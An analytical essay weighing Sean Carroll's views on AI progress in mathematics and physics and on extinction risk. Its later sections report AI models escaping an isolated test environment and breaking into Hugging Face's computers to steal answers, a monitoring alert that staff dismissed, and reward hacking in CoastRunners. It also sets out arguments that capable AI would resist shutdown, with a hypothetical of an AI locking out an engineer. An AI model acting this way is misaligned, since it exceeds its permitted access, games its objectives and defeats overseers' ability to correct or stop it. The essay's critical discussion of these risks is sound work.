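In August 2026, a theoretical computer scientist wrote to the AMA, dreading that AI would soon end his or her career. An OpenAI model had recently solved the Erdős unit distance problem, a famous question about points in the plane. Carroll answered that mathematics was the "prime target", because it consists of proving theorems and a computer can check a proof. Physics and the other sciences were "less on the firing line, but they will eventually get there". He doubted that computers would overtake people on every mathematical problem, but said they might. He also said that LLMs were very bad at coming up with profound new problems, as opposed to small changes to old ones, and that this might never change.

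Carroll uses LLMs mostly for routine work. He told listeners that he uses them "all the time", for example to plot the solutions to equations in a recent paper on a cyclic universe, where the program is short and he can check it. He finds them most useful for popular writing, on subjects he knows well enough to notice their mistakes, but he never lets them write for him. Most of his research consists of working out which equations to solve, and he said LLMs are no good at that. His experience as a physicist informs this judgment, but he also said that he does not use LLMs much in his research.

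Three months later, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude. Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) reported that the proof ran to about 17 million lines of code and that a computer checked every line.

For mathematics, this settles the doubt that Carroll expressed in 2023. Nobody had proved the hypothesis in 167 years, so the proof cannot have been a rearrangement of what people had already said, and three years is a reasonable timescale. Carroll was right that mathematics would come first. He can also fairly point to the exception he made for other approaches, since developers now also train models by rewarding correct solutions to problems that a computer can check. But the systems are still LLMs, and he was still calling them that in August 2026.

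AI progress in physics followed sooner than "eventually" suggests. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes how Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, built a test called TheoPhysEval. Raju and a colleague asked other physicists for unpublished results, so that no model could have memorized the answers. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day. In September 2026 the best models solved about 60 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a final score of 49 out of 50, at less than $3 a problem, according to Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026). In several cases Astra rejected the official answer as wrong, and the physicist who had supplied it found a mistake.

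Low scores on older tests don't give skeptics much support. Sous notes that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32 percent on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. But when he and his colleagues had physicists regrade such tests, they found that many of the faults were in the tests and that the leading models were close to the maximum score.

However, TheoPhysEval does not contradict Carroll's reason for expecting physics to take longer. He explained in August that "conjecture" means different things in mathematics and physics. A proof can settle whether a mathematical conjecture follows from a set of axioms, but only experiments can show whether a conjecture in physics describes nature. An LLM could prove a theorem about a theory of dark matter, but not that the theory correctly describes dark matter. Raju's problems are well-defined calculations with answers that people can verify, so they belong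 to the part of physics that most resembles mathematics. Huxiu reports that AI has not yet led to a major discovery in physics, and that one researcher has used Astra to develop a new approach to quantum gravity that nobody can test.

Carroll's remark about new problems also still stands, mainly because these achievements don't test it. The astrophysicist Adam Frank wrote that people had given OpenAI's machines both the mathematical problems they solved and the history of earlier work on them (Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*). The same is true of Raju's test. Sous agrees with Carroll that the hardest part of physics is usually deciding which calculations matter. His example is Robert Laughlin, who in 1983 explained an effect in a system of electrons too complicated to calculate directly. Laughlin guessed the form of the answer from a few properties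 it had to have, and won a Nobel Prize for it. A fair test would require an AI to choose the problem, and physicists might need years to decide whether it had chosen well.

OpenAI's result on Yang–Mills theory falls between physics and mathematics. Physicists use theories of this type to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei, but mathematicians had no proof that such a theory exists as a consistent mathematical object. OpenAI's AI produced a 1,147-page proof. Huxiu reports that physicists mostly see it as confirming something they already assumed, which fits Carroll's distinction well. In the November AMA on Mindscape, three listeners asked him about it, including whether OpenAI was right to withhold the proof from the public and how much the result matters. In December, others asked whether Claude had really solved the Riemann hypothesis and how much credit its human partner deserved.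 We can't tell from the questions how he answered, so his August views are the latest we can compare with these results.

One of the December questions was how he would feel if AI discovered truths about physics that no human could fully understand. In August he had said that people would still have the task of understanding whatever computers prove, because being told an answer is not the same as knowing it. He had also welcomed Lean, the software mathematicians use to check proofs, as a remedy for published proofs with steps only the author ever understood. But Lean guarantees only that a proof is correct, and nobody can read 17 million lines of code, so people can now be certain that a proof is correct and still have all the work of understanding it left to do.

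## How seriously he takes the risk of catastrophe

Carroll left the risk of extinction to the last few minutes of his November 2023 episode, where he said that worrying too much about it isn't very useful. He described the argument for worrying in two parts. The first is that we should take even a very small chance of destroying humanity very seriously. The second is that developers are building something that will soon be far more intelligent than people, so nobody will be able to outsmart it or stop it from doing what it wants.

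Carroll accepted the part of the argument about the stakes. There are roughly 8 billion people, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone is as bad, on average, as the certain death of 8 million. But he called the part about control, which was meant to show that there is any chance of extinction to worry about, "just kind of nonsense".

Carroll later objected to extending this arithmetic to the far future. In the August 2025 AMA on Mindscape, he criticized a kind of longtermism, the view that people in the distant future matter as much as people alive now. His example was someone who would accept killing a few people today to make humanity 0.001 percent more likely to survive another million years. He said that such calculations are impossible and that people who rely on them are fooling themselves. This is a good objection to calculations that count people in the far future. But the 8 million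 people in the example above are alive today, so someone can share his distrust of longtermism and still find a 1 in 1,000 risk intolerable.

### The argument as its defenders make it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the best-known defenders of the extinction argument, don't base it on a tiny chance. Their 2025 book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares explained the reasoning on two podcasts, in the Future of Life Institute episode *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025) and in an interview on Clearer Thinking.

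The argument starts from the fact that developers "grow" AI systems instead of designing them part by part. Training makes a network behave well, but nobody writes its aims into it or can reliably identify them afterward. Many different aims could produce the same good behavior during training. Soares compares this with evolution, which selected people for having children and produced people who use contraception. A helpful AI may likewise have aims that lead it to behave differently once it has more options.

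An AI system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources, so a capable enough system would have a reason to resist being switched off. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures. With such a system, they would have to develop their safety methods on AI too weak to defeat them, then use those methods on AI that could defeat them, and they would have no second try if the methods failed. Soares therefore wants an international ban on research toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

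Carroll's summary leaves out the explanation of how an AI would come to have bad aims, which is the hardest part to answer and also the most disputable. Good behavior in training doesn't establish whether a system has the right aims, a hidden aim, or any aim stable enough to pursue for years.

Carroll does not seem to have replied to the book. In the October 2025 Mindscape AMA, a month after it came out, listeners asked him whether AI would reduce or deepen political polarization, and what would persuade him that a machine was conscious. Two months earlier, a listener had asked whether all the "AI Armageddon talk" from AI companies was an act, like the staged rivalries of professional wrestling. Carroll agreed that there was plenty of nonsense in the debate, but said that many AI researchers who worry are "completely sincere", and that it is a strategic mistake to suspect otherwise.

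### Why experts disagree

Carroll discussed expert opinion in his October 2023 AMA, after a listener named Johan Falk said he had long been trying to understand why AI experts assess the risks so differently. Carroll returned to the question in his solo episode, saying that people who fear extinction cite the many experts who are worried, but one can also cite many who are not.

He thought generalists should join the discussion because much of it depends on what intelligence, value and morality are. He also thought the people who know most about computers often know less about those subjects. This plausibly explains some of the disagreement, but other parts are technical, such as whether researchers can find out what a network is optimizing for.

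A split among experts does not support being unworried. If you trust two experts equally, and one puts the risk at 10 percent and the other at 0.1 percent, the average of their estimates is about 5 percent. To end up near the lower number, you need a reason to think the worried expert is wrong, and Carroll offered three.

### Whether AI would make us safer overall

One of his replies was that there is also a tiny chance that AI will save humanity. Biological warfare, nuclear war or climate change might be much more likely to destroy us than AI, and help from AI might be our best chance of surviving them. The mere possibility of a catastrophe therefore doesn't show that AI is bad for the world on balance.

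This is correct, but it doesn't show that AI is good on balance. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 2 percent chance of being wiped out this century without advanced AI, and that AI would halve that risk but add some of its own. AI would then make us safer only if it added less than 1 percent. Adding 0.5 percent would bring the total down to about 1.5 percent, while adding 3 percent would raise it to about 4 percent.

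We could also delay building AI rather than give it up entirely. If the original 2 percent is spread evenly over the century, we would lose about 0.1 percentage points of protection by waiting ten years. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced AI's own risk by more than that. So Carroll's reply could be right about AI in general without being an argument against slowing down.

Carroll didn't put a number on the risk. In 2023, the closest he came to giving a probability of extinction was "tiny". In August 2026, when a listener asked how he pictured the world in five and ten years, he said he wasn't convinced he had much talent for such predictions. The best place to look for a figure is the August 2025 AMA, in which a listener asked for his credence in a "techno-singularity", a runaway transformation of human life by technology. But that is different from extinction, and the listener was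 thinking mainly of longer lives and an end to scarcity.

### Whether a dangerous AI has to be like us

Carroll said his real argument was his objection to the idea of "God-like intelligence". He thinks LLMs have no intelligence, values or goals in the human sense, so he considers it a mistake to imagine one as a brilliant person who has turned against us.

Connor Leahy, who led the AI safety company Conjecture, made a version of the extinction argument in 2023 that doesn't rely on this picture. He told Clearer Thinking that people control the planet and chimpanzees don't because intelligence lets us achieve what we want. He argued that we are on track to build machines that do this better than we can, and that if they pursue "some goal or another", it will by default end badly for us. He said the AI wouldn't have to hate anyone for this to happen.

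His argument requires a system that is good at finding ways to reach an objective, and an objective that leaves out something people care about. For example, an AI whose job is to keep a company's website online could treat an engineer who tries to shut it down for repairs as another possible cause of an outage, and block their access. It could do this without resentment, a sense of self or any idea of what a website is for. Carroll's reasons for denying that LLMs have values therefore don't affect this argument, which is close to the one Stuart Russell made to him in 2020.

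His reply also covers only some of the systems people worry about. At the start of the episode he said he would be talking about LLMs and that very different kinds of AI would surely follow. The extinction argument is mostly about those later systems. One listener complained that Carroll was judging AI by models that would be badly out of date within five years, and asked where the technology would be in 20. Carroll could answer that there is no hurry, but whether that is true depends on how long it takes to learn to control such systems as well as how far away they are.

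A better objection to the claim about control, which Carroll did not develop, is that being more intelligent than someone doesn't guarantee that you get your way. A brilliant prisoner can stay locked up for life, and even a very intelligent machine would need money, equipment and time for experiments. The comparison with chimpanzees also leaves out how people came to dominate them. A human alone in a forest has no great advantage over a chimpanzee, and our power comes largely from our numbers and knowledge accumulated over generations. Leahy had part of an answer, since computers are faster than brains and programs are easier to copy, so a single capable system could become a large population much sooner than humans did. But the outcome would then depend on how much access people give these systems, and not on intelligence alone.

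### Harms that already exist

Carroll thought AI was important, and said the open question was whether its impact would be as big as that of smartphones or as big as that of electricity. Smartphones were his lower limit, and he thought people underestimate how much smartphones have changed our lives, including by harming young people's mental health. In the August 2026 AMA on Mindscape, he kept the lower limit at "cell phones" but put the upper limit much higher.

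In 2023, Carroll wanted people to worry about the risks they could already see. He listed misinformation, fakes and statements that sound reasonable but are false. He also mentioned programs used to judge whether someone is ill or should get parole, a job or health insurance. He said these programs are usually pretty good but make mistakes.

By 2026 he had examples from universities and companies. He described a professor at Brown University whose students had usually averaged about 70 percent on take-home exams and suddenly averaged 95. When the professor moved the next exam into the classroom, several students dropped the course, and only two or three of about 50 matched their earlier grade. Carroll blamed universities as well as students, because universities had taught students to aim for grades, assuming that anyone who worked for a good grade would learn something. He no longer gives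 take-home exams. He also mentioned companies that replaced employees with AI and then found they needed the employees back.

He hoped that dealing with harms like these would also take care of the extreme ones. He argued in 2023 that if we work hard to regulate present-day AI, we will become much better at controlling it, and extinction will become much less likely. In that episode he called for care and regulation, but not a pause.

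This argument has some merit. Suppose a law required outside experts to test any program that advises on parole. Governments would soon have trained inspectors, better testing methods and a system for reporting failures, all of which would be useful for more dangerous AI. Laws are also easier to pass when voters have seen the harm they address.

But the approach could fail if the worst harms differ from the everyday ones. A faulty hiring program makes many small mistakes that show up in statistics, so its owner can correct it. Regulators can't learn this way from a disaster that happens only once, which is why Soares emphasizes that there are no retries. Inspection also works only if a system behaves the same during a test as afterward. That assumption is safe for a parole program, but less safe for a system that can tell when someone is testing it.

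Rules about the use of AI on the public also don't cover what happens inside companies before they release anything. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. Gold (2026), in *What went wrong*, pointed out that biologists who experiment on dangerous viruses work under strict rules to prevent leaks, while no such rules exist for AI agents. Good laws on misinformation, parole and hiring would not have prevented the break-in. That would have required rules about testing, which someone focused on present harms might not have thought to write.

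A listener who thought Carroll was wrong about risk had proposed something closer to this in a comment on the 2023 episode. The listener wrote that as AI becomes more capable, developers should have to "show us your guarantees", as they do with other fundamental technologies. The listener also warned that control would have to outpace the spread of dangerous methods to people who will ignore any limit.

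### Human carelessness and the OpenAI test

In August 2026, a listener asked Carroll if he was an optimist. He said he didn't know, and used the Hugging Face break-in as an example in his answer. He called AI "very, very, very dangerous", but only because of "good old natural human stupidity". He expects people to let an AI out of its box themselves and allow it to do things that could be disastrous. He doesn't expect it to become superintelligent and talk its way out. He said there will be AI disasters, but did not say that any of them would threaten humanity's survival.

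Carroll says OpenAI had safeguards that would have prevented the break-in, but turned them off to be a little more efficient because it didn't think they mattered much. According to OpenAI (2026), it ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from attempting cyberattacks so that it could measure the models' full ability, and they then broke out of an isolated environment. Carroll was right that people chose to remove a safeguard, but this was part of the test's design, not a shortcut. His image of people opening the box is also misleading, since OpenAI had tried to keep the models contained.

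Other evidence supports him better. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool had alerted the company to suspicious activity by its AI agents on June 27. The staff on call investigated and decided they didn't need to stop the test. This is the kind of human error Carroll had in mind. He had suspected something similar at OpenAI in 2023, when he said one plausible explanation for Sam Altman's firing was that some board members thought the company was moving too fast without proper safeguards.

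The damage was limited, but Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers considered it the first real case of the loss of control researchers had long feared. Booth also noted that it could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid. The models were not superintelligent, so the case supports Carroll's view that AI can be dangerous without being godlike.

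However, carelessness explains why the models had the opportunity to do this, not why they took it. OpenAI had asked them to exploit vulnerable software as a test of skill, but nobody had asked them to attack another company and steal the answers. They did so to get a good result, and OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on that narrow goal. OpenAI also found a few cases where models had gotten into accounts on outside services during other tests.

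Similar behavior occurs even when nobody has removed a safeguard. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program they had trained to get a high score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the program circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets repeatedly, which earned it more points than human players usually got. This is far milder than the break-in, since nobody was harmed, but it is the same kind of problem, in which a system finds a way to score well that its developers did not want.

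Carroll could call this human carelessness too, because people chose what to reward. But if every fault in an AI system counts as its developers' carelessness, he disagrees much less with Soares, who also thinks the danger comes from people building things they don't understand. It is more useful to ask what would fix the problem. Better procedures would be enough if the models had merely been left unguarded, but if they also tend to look for routes that nobody wants them to take, developers have to change the models as well. OpenAI concluded that it needed to do both.

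Carroll's low opinion of human competence also makes it harder to share his hope that regulation will handle the extreme risks. The people who write and enforce the rules are no less likely to be careless than those who run the tests, and some of them will have to decide, as OpenAI's staff did in June, whether a warning is serious enough to stop for.
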